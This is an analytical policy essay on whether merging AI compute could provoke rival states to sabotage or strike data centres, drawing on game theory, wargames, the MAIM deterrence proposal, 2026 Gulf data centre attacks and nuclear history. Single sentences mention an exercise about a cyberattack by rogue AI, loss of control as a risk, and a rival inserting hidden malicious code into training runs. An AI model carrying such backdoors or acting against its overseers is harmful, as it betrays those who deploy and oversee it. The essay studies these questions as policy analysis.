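This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country follows its own interest and both end up worse off than if they had shown restraint. If the left side is smaller than *c*, the game becomes a coordination game, in which each country prefers caution as long as it expects the other to be cautious.

The table shows one country's expected payoffs when *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *c* = 3. These numbers are only an illustration.

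| This country's choice | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, *x* = 0.25 | 6 | 1 |
| Accelerates, *x* = 0.25 | 5 | 3 |
| Cautious, *x* = 0.10 | 6 | −0.2 |
| Accelerates, *x* = 0.10 | 6.2 | 3 |

When *x* is 0.25, each country should be cautious if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will be. In general, the confidence it needs is (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) ÷ *c*. If the ability to merge compute makes acceleration more effective and reduces *x* to 0.10, even certainty that the other will be cautious is not enough. The possibility of a quick merger can therefore undermine restraint before any merger happens.

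In a second version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly until one of them develops AGI. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings better returns in the meantime. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates, but the threat works only if the country making it can detect the other's acceleration. The model leaves out attacks and differences in strength between the countries, so it is better at explaining why they might race than why they might fight.

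*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, does allow the two sides to interfere with each other. In its simplest game, the United States' and China's economies would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes competition worse. Cooperation can become possible when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. Repeated play hurts cooperation in this paper but helps it in the other RAND paper, which is a reason to treat these results as consequences of each model's assumptions and not as forecasts.

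Katzke and Futerman argue that a race is so dangerous to everyone that each side would rather show restraint if it could trust the other to do the same, so they reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, and 2 and 0 if only one side races. Their table gives the 2 to the side that shows restraint, which would make restraint best in every case, so the two numbers are presumably reversed. With that correction, a state should show restraint if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will.

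That threshold is only 11% because the worst outcome, facing a racing rival alone, has a payoff of zero. Yet Katzke and Futerman also assume that states see being at an adversary's mercy as a worst-case scenario. If we change the zero to −10, the required confidence rises to 58%. Restraint remains possible, but it depends much more on verification when states fear domination.

### What exercises and games show

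The best-known game about such a race is Intelligence Rising, in which players typically form four teams representing governments and technology companies. Its developers have drawn lessons from 43 games over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), they found that a race between companies generally emerges, and that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Katzke and Futerman cite the same finding to support their argument. The developers suggest that a lagging state would feel justified in attacking if no treaty protected its independence after deployment.

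The games were not a neutral test of how governments behave, partly because the developers designed them to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Players who are told that transformative AI is coming have also already accepted much of what real leaders may doubt. The results also depend on who plays. In one five-player game, the person playing China had experience with the game and used secret moves from the start, while the American team tried to negotiate an international agreement to stop advanced AI. Another group might have reversed these roles.

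A different tabletop game more closely resembled a compute merger. The leading laboratory began with about 20% of the world's AI systems and at one point had slightly more than half. Conventional missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's compute. This shows that players could imagine such an attack and thought it worth making, but a single game is not evidence of how often it would happen.

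In RAND exercises on how the American government might respond to AGI, participants who believed AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). That response would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. The result fits RAND's preventive-attack study, since recommendations varied with belief even when people faced the same scenario. But participants were not randomly assigned their beliefs, and those who worried about AGI may already have been more hawkish.

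Leaders may also have to act before they know who is responsible for a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants acted as senior American national security officials during a cyberattack by rogue AI. Identifying the source of the attack was a central difficulty. A government already alarmed by a rival's merger might be too quick to blame that rival.

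*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticises claims about AI's effect on stability for relying on literature reviews, imagined scenarios, and wargames that illustrate a problem without testing it. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes a better approach, in which researchers design games like experiments, change one condition at a time and run them often enough for statistical analysis. To test the effect of a rapid merger, researchers could give half the groups a scenario with a sudden transfer of chips and the other half a scenario in which the same capacity changes hands over three years.

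A few runs of an exercise give only a rough estimate of how often groups attack. If four independent groups all chose to attack, the true rate among similar groups could still be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. Even hundreds of runs would measure only how such players behave under the rules of the game, not how often a real government would attack, because players do not bear the consequences of a war.

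## Whether a rival could stop the shift by sabotage or attack

A rival that feared a compute merger would have reason to attack only if force or sabotage could stop the shift in power with consequences it could bear (premise P4). Covert sabotage might take little effort but would probably delay the shift by months at most. Large strikes could do more but would risk war between nuclear powers. A merger that changes only who directs the chips is harder to attack because the chips stay scattered across many sites.

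### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that sabotage is easy enough to deter any state from seeking dominance through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

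Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the premise that a state would fear for its survival if a rival alone had superintelligence. They add that AI projects are easier to sabotage than to protect because they depend on large, exposed facilities. They therefore expect threatened states to intervene, first with espionage and covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, and finally with strikes on data centres. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They claim that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers and that governments should try to make it more stable.

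Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an IAPS essay, separates these two claims and estimates how likely the first is to hold. Delaney takes the United States as the leader and China as the state that might attack:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
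- If both hold, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three estimates gives a probability of about 25%. The estimates are one analyst's judgements. Lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the result to 15%, and raising each by ten points would increase it to 39%. The second estimate is the closest to P4, but it covers both whether China could cause such a delay and whether it would choose to.

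There is little public evidence that fear of sabotage restrains anyone. American companies are still building data centres very quickly, and nobody has shown that a government slowed an AI project because it expected an attack. A defender of MAIM could answer that the threat will matter only when superintelligence is close, but then MAIM is a forecast and does not yet describe how states behave.

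### When a rival would act

AI capability grows gradually, unlike a nuclear launch, which is an obvious event. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the red lines for AI development are unclear and that states could not monitor them. Delaney adds that the leader could enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single increase seemed worth a war. It would be hard to tell even when AI-driven AI research began, though that is the most natural candidate for a red line.

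Delaney gives two replies in an essay that draws partly on an answer to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. First, vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no incursion would. Second, a state can show where its limits are by starting with minor sabotage, which leaves time to negotiate.

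Both replies are reasonable, but the second assumes the victim recognises minor sabotage as a warning. It also assumes the attacker has time to escalate slowly, which it might not have if AI research suddenly accelerated.

A merger gives a rival a clearer red line than gradual growth does, because it happens on a particular date. But it may be a poor guide to danger, since a single company could make a dangerous advance without merging. A rival that treated every large merger as a red line would also be threatening war over ordinary business deals.

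The rival could also act after the merger is complete, because the merged data centres remain possible targets during the months or years it takes to turn pooled compute into military power. A transfer as quick as the Colossus 1 lease would therefore not by itself make the shift impossible to stop. The rival would have much less time if the new owner could use the chips for cyber operations immediately.

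### How long an attack would delay the leader

MIRI doubts that sabotage could deny a determined state further progress. The growth of computing capacity supports this doubt, because most of the chips a country will have in a year's time do not exist yet. Suppose that its stock grows by a factor *g* each year, an attack destroys a share *s* of it, and a share *f* of the planned new chips still arrives. If there are no further attacks, the country returns to its earlier size after

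months to recover = 12 × ln(1 + *s*/*f*) / ln(*g*)

The table uses the latest world growth rate of 2.6-fold a year.

| Share of compute destroyed | All new chips arrive | Half arrive | A tenth arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.8 months | 5.1 months | 15.7 months |
| 50% | 5.1 months | 8.7 months | 22.5 months |
| 90% | 8.1 months | 12.9 months | 28.9 months |

If chip deliveries continued, an attacker would have to destroy about 61% of the country's compute to set it back by Delaney's six months. Cutting off new chips would delay it much longer, although an attack on Taiwan's chip factories would also reduce China's own supply.

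The real delay could be longer than the formula's estimate, because investors might stop paying for sites that a foreign power had just shown it could destroy, and damaged power equipment could be hard to replace. The delay could also be shorter, because the defender could move chips from less important work.

A government could also respond to an attack by merging the computing capacity that survived. At the end of 2025, the five American developers with the most computing capacity had 6.1 million H100e in total. If an attack destroyed 70% of that and Washington put the rest under one management, the resulting project would have 1.8 million H100e, slightly more than OpenAI alone had before the attack. The attack would still harm the country, but it would bring about the merger without making the leading project any smaller.

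Sabotage can also work without destroying chips. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then refuse to rely on their own models for sensitive work. The delay would depend on how long checking the models took, which nobody outside the affected project could easily estimate.

A short delay might be enough for a rival concerned only about a merger. If the rival's own progress continued, a six-month setback would cancel most or all of the capability the five developers might gain by merging.

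### Blame and retaliation

In his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller thinks no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because few have the means and American sensors would detect the attack. Cyberattacks and sabotage are easier to deny, so they are hard to deter by threatening retaliation. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to conceal may have limited effects. However, even a tiny chance of success can make an attempt worthwhile if it costs almost nothing.

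Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on deterrence, which is hard to achieve through secret sabotage. A state that sabotages a rival without being identified avoids retaliation, but it doesn't deter the rival, whose developers might blame faulty software and start again. To deter the rival, the state has to let it know who was responsible, and it then loses much of the protection that secrecy gave it.

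A calculation shows why the type of attack matters. Suppose covert sabotage has a 60% chance of preventing a loss of 5 units and a 10% chance of starting a war in which the attacker would lose 40. The expected benefit is 3 units and the expected loss from war is 4, so the attacker should hold back. If its leaders believe they face lasting domination and value that loss at 20, the expected benefit rises to 12 and sabotage looks attractive. An open strike might succeed 80% of the time but lead to war half the time. Its expected benefit would be 16 and its expected loss from war 20, so even these leaders should reject it.

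Nuclear weapons are the main reason to expect a war to be very destructive. Mueller argues that American nuclear and conventional forces do much to discourage large attacks on the country's infrastructure, and that much the same is true of China. He also expects that neither side would consider a nuclear response to violence below a certain level, but that level would be uncertain in advance. Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces that an attack on it might seem more aggressive than the attacker intended.

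Retaliation limited to AI might deter less. A March 2025 RAND commentary by Mueller, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr compared the problem to chess, where a losing side might happily give up a rook to take a queen. The comparison makes sense if the attacker can stop one decisive project, but less sense for compute in general. The United States has 72 units of compute for every 10 in China. If each destroyed 5 of the other's units, the American advantage would grow from about 7 to 1 to more than 13 to 1. Delaney notes that Russia may have a stronger motive to attack than China, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

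Strikes have also entered the American policy debate. In a CNAS study published in August 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, discussed ways to stop China from reaching AGI first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that he thinks cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls missile and bomb attacks the most dangerous option. Bulgarian news report *Съветник на Обама*, from Dir.bg, quotes him as saying that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed in their relations.

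CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, which is less like a plan to bomb China than headlines suggested. At an event on the study, Stokes said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should examine such scenarios, according to AzerNews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. He also wants the government to work out what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures. This is sensible preparation for a decision leaders might face. But Dir.bg criticizes the study for not working through China's likely response to bombing, and that criticism is serious because P4 depends on that response.

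Chinese commentators responded angrily to the discussion of such attacks. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, a comment in a state-run newspaper, likened talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and stressed that both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. It argued that the global digital order would collapse once governments could call any supercomputer, chip plant or power grid a strategic threat. 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from a Chinese news site, reported criticism that the idea was extremely reckless and would push technological competition towards open war.

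Press commentary suggests that Beijing would find it hard to present the bombing of data centres to its public as a limited warning, though it can't establish how the Chinese government would respond to an attack. MAIM works best if both sides see sabotage as one step in a series they both understand, and the reaction to Stokes gives no sign that they do.

### The attacks of 2026

States and criminals have long hacked data centres, but Egypt Independent describes physical attacks on them as unique to 2026. After the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March. Debris from a drone brought down in Bahrain damaged a third, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Iranian state media claimed Iran targeted the Bahrain site for supporting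 American military and intelligence operations.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Amazon confirmed structural damage and interrupted power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Banking apps stopped working across the Emirates. The Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (2026) contrasts the low cost of the attack with the facilities' value of hundreds of millions of dollars. Asia Society adds that businesses in the region lost access to software, and that an American-Israeli missile hit an Iranian bank's digital security centre in Tehran a week later.

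Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to strike. By a later count from Egypt Independent, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf. Iran hit Amazon's Bahrain site with missiles a second time after an attack on 30 April, and satellite images showed extensive damage. Iran also threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates that belongs to Stargate, OpenAI's building programme, but did not attack it.

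These events show that fairly cheap weapons can disable expensive computing facilities. They are much weaker evidence that an attack could stop a major power's AI programme. The damaged Amazon sites provided cloud services, and there is no public evidence that their loss delayed a leading AI model. Iran was also already at war, so attacking the sites added less risk than it would have in peacetime. Delaney similarly argues that if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, strikes on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish. A merger might then influence what the two sides attacked without having caused the war.

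### Protecting and dispersing sites

Most American and Chinese data centres are in their home countries, which gives them some protection, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. Sites in the Gulf are easier to reach, and Brookings points out that no agreement with a host state can guarantee their physical safety. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. If much of its compute moved there, the United States might have to promise more military protection. Training doesn't need to be close to users, so companies could keep their most important training runs at home and serve customers from data centres abroad.

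Data centres can be vulnerable even on a country's own territory. Experts quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) warn that physical strikes and cyberattacks could damage American data centres, and that national security agencies have little spare capacity to replace losses in wartime. Their warning concerns immediate military needs. A country might recover its total computing capacity within a year but still lack a vital service during the first week of a war.

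Delaney considers whether the United States could continue its AI programme in hardened underground facilities or by training across many sites. He notes that compute is currently very centralised and that such protection would take so much time and money that China might catch up. Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground sites, jamming and air defence as possible defences, but doubts that they would reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones or protect the supporting power supply. Mueller adds that partial protection may achieve little because an attacker can target whatever remains exposed.

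Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory have modelled how many such weak points there are. According to Help Net Security, their model treats a country's AI capability as the product of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. In it, two competing countries each try to increase their own supply and reduce the other's, either by physical attack or by indirect means such as cyber operations and economic pressure. The researchers estimated the power, water and floor space of 11 American and Chinese data centres.

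The model helps identify what a state might need to protect, but it cannot be used to estimate how long an attack would delay anyone. It has no numerical simulation, and the researchers call their forecasts notional. They also assume that chips deliver 90% of their theoretical peak computation, whereas Epoch AI assumes 30% for a large training run. This error would matter little when comparing two countries with similar chips and software, but a great deal when estimating how much work a damaged site could still do.

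Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal requires AI sites to remain vulnerable, because sabotage can deter only if it would work. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want the strictest cybersecurity. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable enough, because its AI industry is large, has many duplicate facilities, and belongs mostly to private companies. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* suggests a less destructive use of this vulnerability, in which states use their ability to sabotage each other's AI projects as leverage to demand transparency.

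### What a merger changes

A merger that moves compute to a few large sites makes the combined project easier to attack. By the Maryland and Sandia estimates, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is equivalent to about 471,000 high-end processors. If we treat these as H100s, four sites of this size could hold all of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and 13 could hold all the compute that the five best-supplied developers used.

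A merger by contract or government order usually leaves the chips where they are. To reduce the merged project to OpenAI's former size, an attacker would have to destroy about 71% of the project's compute, or ten sites as large as New Carlisle. Before the merger, an attacker could have eliminated OpenAI's compute by destroying four sites of that size. The actual number of sites would be higher in both cases because many are smaller. Newer sites are larger, but the developers' total compute has also grown. Ten or more strikes on American soil would be a major act of war, and the government could replace some of the losses with chips from companies outside the project.

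Common management may create weaknesses that separately run sites do not have. If all five developers adopted the same software, accounts and security procedures, one successful intrusion could affect sites that had been separate. Merging their teams would also give more people access to the most valuable models. The new managers could limit these risks by keeping some systems apart, but they would lose some of the efficiency they merged to gain.

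Compute that a state seizes abroad is also vulnerable to its former owner, which may choose to destroy it rather than let a rival use it. The owner could say it was recovering its own property or denying the rival its use, so this might be somewhat less likely to cause escalation than an attack on the rival's own data centres. When allies merge their compute, the most exposed sites may be in the weaker members' territory, where an attack is less likely to bring a nuclear response.

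A rival might also have better options than attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that China could very likely steal an American model, and could harden its nuclear forces to keep a credible deterrent without leading in AI. Theft could remove much of the lead in model quality that a merger created, and it would carry far less risk of war than bombing ten data centres.

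## How far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

A state that can always retaliate with nuclear weapons has less to fear from a rival's compute merger, even if it can neither match nor sabotage the merger. This protection looks fairly robust against a rival's lead in AI. Comparing compute itself with nuclear weapons is misleading, however. The nuclear balance became more stable once each side could secure its means of retaliation, but holding compute does not give a state a similarly secure way to retaliate.

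### What stability means in nuclear strategy

*Anything But Simple* (Ford, 2013) notes that strategic stability has no generally agreed definition. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, nuclear specialists most often use a two-part definition that covers incentives to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) and incentives to build up a nuclear force (arms-race stability). PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) attributes this definition to the American official Edward Warner and calls it one of the narrowest available.

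The theory of crisis stability owes much to the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), gives the example of a householder and a burglar, both armed, who meet at night. Both may want the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

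In one of Schelling's models, peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A successful surprise attack gains the attacker *h* and costs the victim *h*. Each side has a warning system that detects an attack, and so prevents surprise, with probability *R*. Attacking an unprepared opponent is therefore worth *s* = (1 − *R*) × *h* on average. If a state thinks its opponent will attack with probability *P*, waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *P* × *s*, and attacking is worth (1 − *P*) × *s*. It should wait as long as

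*P* < 1 − *s*

If *h* is 0.9 and neither side has any warning, a state should attack once it sees more than a 10% chance that its opponent will. If warning systems work 90% of the time, the threshold rises to 91%.

But warning systems also give false alarms. A state that fears attack may set its system to react to weaker evidence, which makes false alarms more likely and gives its opponent more to fear. Schelling compares this to the multiplier in economics. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 2% plus a fraction *k* of the other side's chance. Both chances settle at 2% ÷ (1 − *k*), which is 4% if *k* is 0.5 and 20% if *k* is 0.9. If *k* reaches 1, they no longer settle at a stable level.

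Schelling's remedy is to protect weapons before people, because he thinks the balance is stable only if neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back. By this standard, 200 bombers safe from attack are worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving. He suggested that Americans should hope nobody would find a way to detect submarines, although they had to keep working on it. If both sides had submarines that nobody could find, neither would gain by striking first.

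Larger arsenals can also be more stable than small ones. Suppose a state has *N* missiles, needs *S* of them to survive, and faces attacking missiles that each have an even chance of destroying one. To bring it down to *S*, the attacker must fire

*N* × log₂(*N*/*S*)

With *S* at 100, an attacker needs 200 missiles against 200, 800 against 400, and 2,400 against 800. The required ratio rises from 1:1 to 3:1 as the arsenals grow, so a small secret addition to a large arsenal achieves little.

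By the end of the Cold War, both governments had adopted much of this reasoning. The *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990) lists their shared aims: forces more likely to survive an attack, fewer incentives for a nuclear first strike, and an appropriate relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. They also planned to reduce the number of warheads on each missile, tell each other every January how their forces would change that year, and lower the risk of war from an "unexpected technological breakthrough".

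However, states do not always want stability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's work, points out that he was also advising President Kennedy on how to use nuclear weapons to coerce the Soviet Union over Berlin. A government with a large lead in compute might likewise prefer the leverage from that lead to a stable balance.

### What would correspond for compute

The nearest counterpart to a nuclear first strike is attacking a rival's data centres before it can attack yours. The incentive to strike first is usually much weaker than with nuclear weapons, because a successful nuclear first strike destroys the weapons the victim would use to retaliate, while an attack on data centres leaves the victim's missiles, aircraft and submarines intact. Cyber operations are a possible exception. If both sides needed large amounts of compute to run their best cyber weapons, whoever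 struck first could weaken the other's response. Each side would then have reason to attack out of fear that the other was about to, which Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Compute is more likely to cause a preventive attack than a pre-emptive one, because a lagging state would mainly fear that its rival was growing too strong. Better warning of an attack would not relieve that fear.

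Arms-race stability has almost no counterpart in computing. A state with enough nuclear weapons to survive a first strike and destroy its enemy's cities gains little by building more. Nobody knows of an amount of compute that would be enough, and companies would keep buying chips to serve customers even if governments felt secure. Schelling's result about large arsenals does not apply to compute either, because it depends on the absolute number of missiles that survive. If every laboratory doubled its compute, a merger of all of them would still multiply the largest one's capacity by the same factor.

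Compute also grows faster than nuclear arsenals, which changed slowly enough for a yearly exchange of plans to suit them. At the latest world growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, a country's compute would grow by 10% in about five weeks, so a January declaration would soon be out of date.

The most important difference is second-strike capability. If two rivals moved all their nuclear missiles to underground sites that no attack could reach, both could relax, since neither could disarm the other. If they moved all their chips there instead, the state with less compute would continue to fall behind and could no longer stop its rival by sabotage. Securing its own data centres would not protect it from a more capable AI.

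Supporters of MAIM would fill this gap by keeping data centres exposed to attack, much as Schelling treated cities as hostages that guaranteed good behaviour. A lagging state might also feel safer if it could always obtain models only a few months behind the best. But neither arrangement is as dependable as a hidden submarine, so a state that fears a rival's compute would still have to rely on its nuclear weapons as a last resort.

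### Monopoly and preventive war, 1945–1964

From July 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and its leaders knew the monopoly would eventually end. The bargaining model shows why a state in this position might attack while it is ahead, and some prominent people proposed something close to that. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, US Navy secretary Francis Matthews argued in a public speech for starting a war to secure peace. President Truman's administration disowned the speech, and the Air Force soon suspended the head of its Air War College for similar remarks.

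The American nuclear monopoly was less useful than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, with few aircraft able to deliver them. The Soviet army might have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack, and many American leaders thought an unprovoked war would be wrong. The monopoly also didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. A merged AI project could face the same problem, because its lead might disappear before its government had turned that lead into usable power.

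The Soviet Union was the weaker side and the American bomb plainly threatened it, but it built its own bomb with the help of stolen designs rather than attack American nuclear facilities. Wildeford expects China to do something close to this if it falls behind in AI.

In 1963 the United States expected China to test a nuclear bomb and considered whether to prevent it. President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, showed no interest. State Department planners then concluded that a Chinese bomb would not greatly alter the balance of power. They also thought that bombing the known sites would delay China by a few years at best, and that they might have missed others. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked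 attack but left the option open in case war with China began for another reason. China tested its bomb a month later.

American officials held back despite having plenty of warning and overwhelming military superiority, so this case supports the view that leaders compare the size of a shift with the likely results of an attack. A rival would have similar reasons to hold back if it expected a merger to bring five months of progress and an attack to delay the project without ending it. But Johnson's advisers expected nuclear deterrence to work against China. A government that expected a merger to defeat deterrence would not have that reason for restraint.

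### Cuba in 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the closest parallel to a compute merger, because in both cases one actor increases what it can do by redirecting equipment that already exists. In mid-1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping missiles to Cuba, all of types it already had in service. The 40 launchers it planned there would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet land-based missiles that could reach the continental United States.

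American leaders disagreed about how much the Soviet missiles in Cuba mattered. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought they hardly changed the military balance, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought they changed it substantially. Kennedy later said they would have changed the balance politically, because "appearances contribute to reality". If officials could disagree this much about a few dozen missiles whose range and purpose they understood, they would probably disagree more about a merger of data centres.

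Time also affected the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles on 16 October, before all of them were ready to fire, and many of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. Several days of secret discussion led him to choose a naval blockade instead. If he had had only two days to decide, he might well have chosen the air strike. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

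A rival would usually have more time to respond to a compute merger than to a nuclear threat. Soviet missiles could have hit American cities within minutes of a launch order, whereas turning pooled compute into military power could take months or years.

A settlement like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis would be harder to reach over merged computing capacity. The Soviet Union could put its missiles back on ships, and American aircraft could photograph them on the decks. A government could return merged data centres to their former managers, but the project would keep whatever it had learned, and photographs could not show who was directing the chips. The Soviet Union also built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles over the decade after the crisis, and a state forced to reverse a merger might similarly respond by building more computing capacity.

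### Multiple warheads, missile defence and the fear of breakout

Breakout is a quick move from a permitted or latent capability to a decisive one, before others can respond. Around 1970, two technologies made both superpowers worry about it: multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let a single missile send warheads to several targets, and anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which could shoot down incoming warheads.

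Schelling's arithmetic shows why multiple warheads were destabilising. Reducing 800 missiles to 100 takes 2,400 warheads if each has an even chance of destroying its target. An attacker with one warhead per missile needs 2,400 missiles. With three per missile, as on the American Minuteman III, it needs 800, and with ten, as on some Soviet SS-18s, it needs only 240. Such missiles are also attractive targets, because one incoming warhead can destroy ten. This is why the 1990 joint statement singled out land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

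Computing capacity resembles nuclear weapons in two ways. First, better algorithms can multiply what existing chips achieve, as MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile) did for existing missiles, and a rival counting equipment would not see the change. The 1972 American-Soviet agreement on offensive weapons limited missile launchers but not warheads, and both sides then added warheads. A limit on chips would leave a similar gap for algorithms. Second, a merger that gathers chips at a few large sites makes each site a more valuable target.

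Another worry was that a thin missile defence, though unable to stop a full nuclear attack, might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. The ABM Treaty of 1972 therefore allowed each side only two small defended areas, later reduced to one. It also restricted large radars. Because these took years to build, a state that wanted to break out of the treaty would have had to start with construction its rival could see.

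In 1999 the American and Russian governments still described the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as of fundamental importance to strategic stability (*US-Russia Statement on Nuclear Disarmament Issues*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999). The United States withdrew from it in 2002. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon observes that Russian concern about American defences seems to have encouraged new weapons that avoid them, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. The United States never built a defence that could stop a large Russian attack, so the fear of breakout, that it might one day build one, seems to have been enough to prompt an expensive response.

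New data centres resemble the radars because they take a long time to build and outsiders can see them. A merger of existing data centres requires no such construction. The sites already have an innocent purpose, so the slow and visible part of breakout is over before anyone decides to break out.

### Breakout time in Iran

Governments tried to quantify this danger in Iran's case by estimating breakout time, the minimum time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The agreement aimed to extend it to at least a year by limiting Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment, and by 2024 American officials put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

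Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, although American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Iran's short breakout time was only one of Israel's reasons to attack, which also included the weakness of Iran's allies and air defences. But it helps explain why a state might attack a rival's capability without waiting for proof that the rival intends to use it. If breakout takes less time than detecting it and organising a response, a state that waits for proof will act too late.

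For compute, the equivalent would be the time from a decision to merge until the merged project could do something decisive. Judging by the Colossus 1 lease, the transfer itself might take a month. The rest is much harder to estimate because nobody can say how many H100e are enough for a decisive AI system, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. A nervous government might assume a low figure for compute and act against a merger that posed no danger.

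Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Neither did Iraq when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, nor Syria when Israel did the same in 2007. These cases are therefore poor evidence that China would bomb American data centres or that the United States would bomb Chinese ones.

### Compute and enriched uranium

Sastry, Heim and colleagues develop the comparison with uranium in more detail in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models. Similarly, mines and mills produce concentrated uranium ore, which centrifuges enrich for reactors or bombs. Both processes are slow, expensive and open to monitoring, and both can serve peaceful or harmful purposes. The match is not exact, because a chip does the processing and so is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. A data centre is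 more like an enrichment plant.

In one respect, compute may be easier to control than nuclear technology. Each dual-use good covered by nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some stages of chip production depend on a single company. But Sastry and colleagues also point out that chips aren't radioactive, so border inspectors can't detect them the way they detect nuclear material.

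Trained models have no close nuclear equivalent. A stolen bomb design is of little use without fissile material, which is hard to make, whereas a stolen model is useful almost immediately because running it takes far less compute than training it did. This makes a lead in AI less durable than a lead in nuclear weapons, and a treaty limiting chips could fail even if inspectors accounted for every chip.

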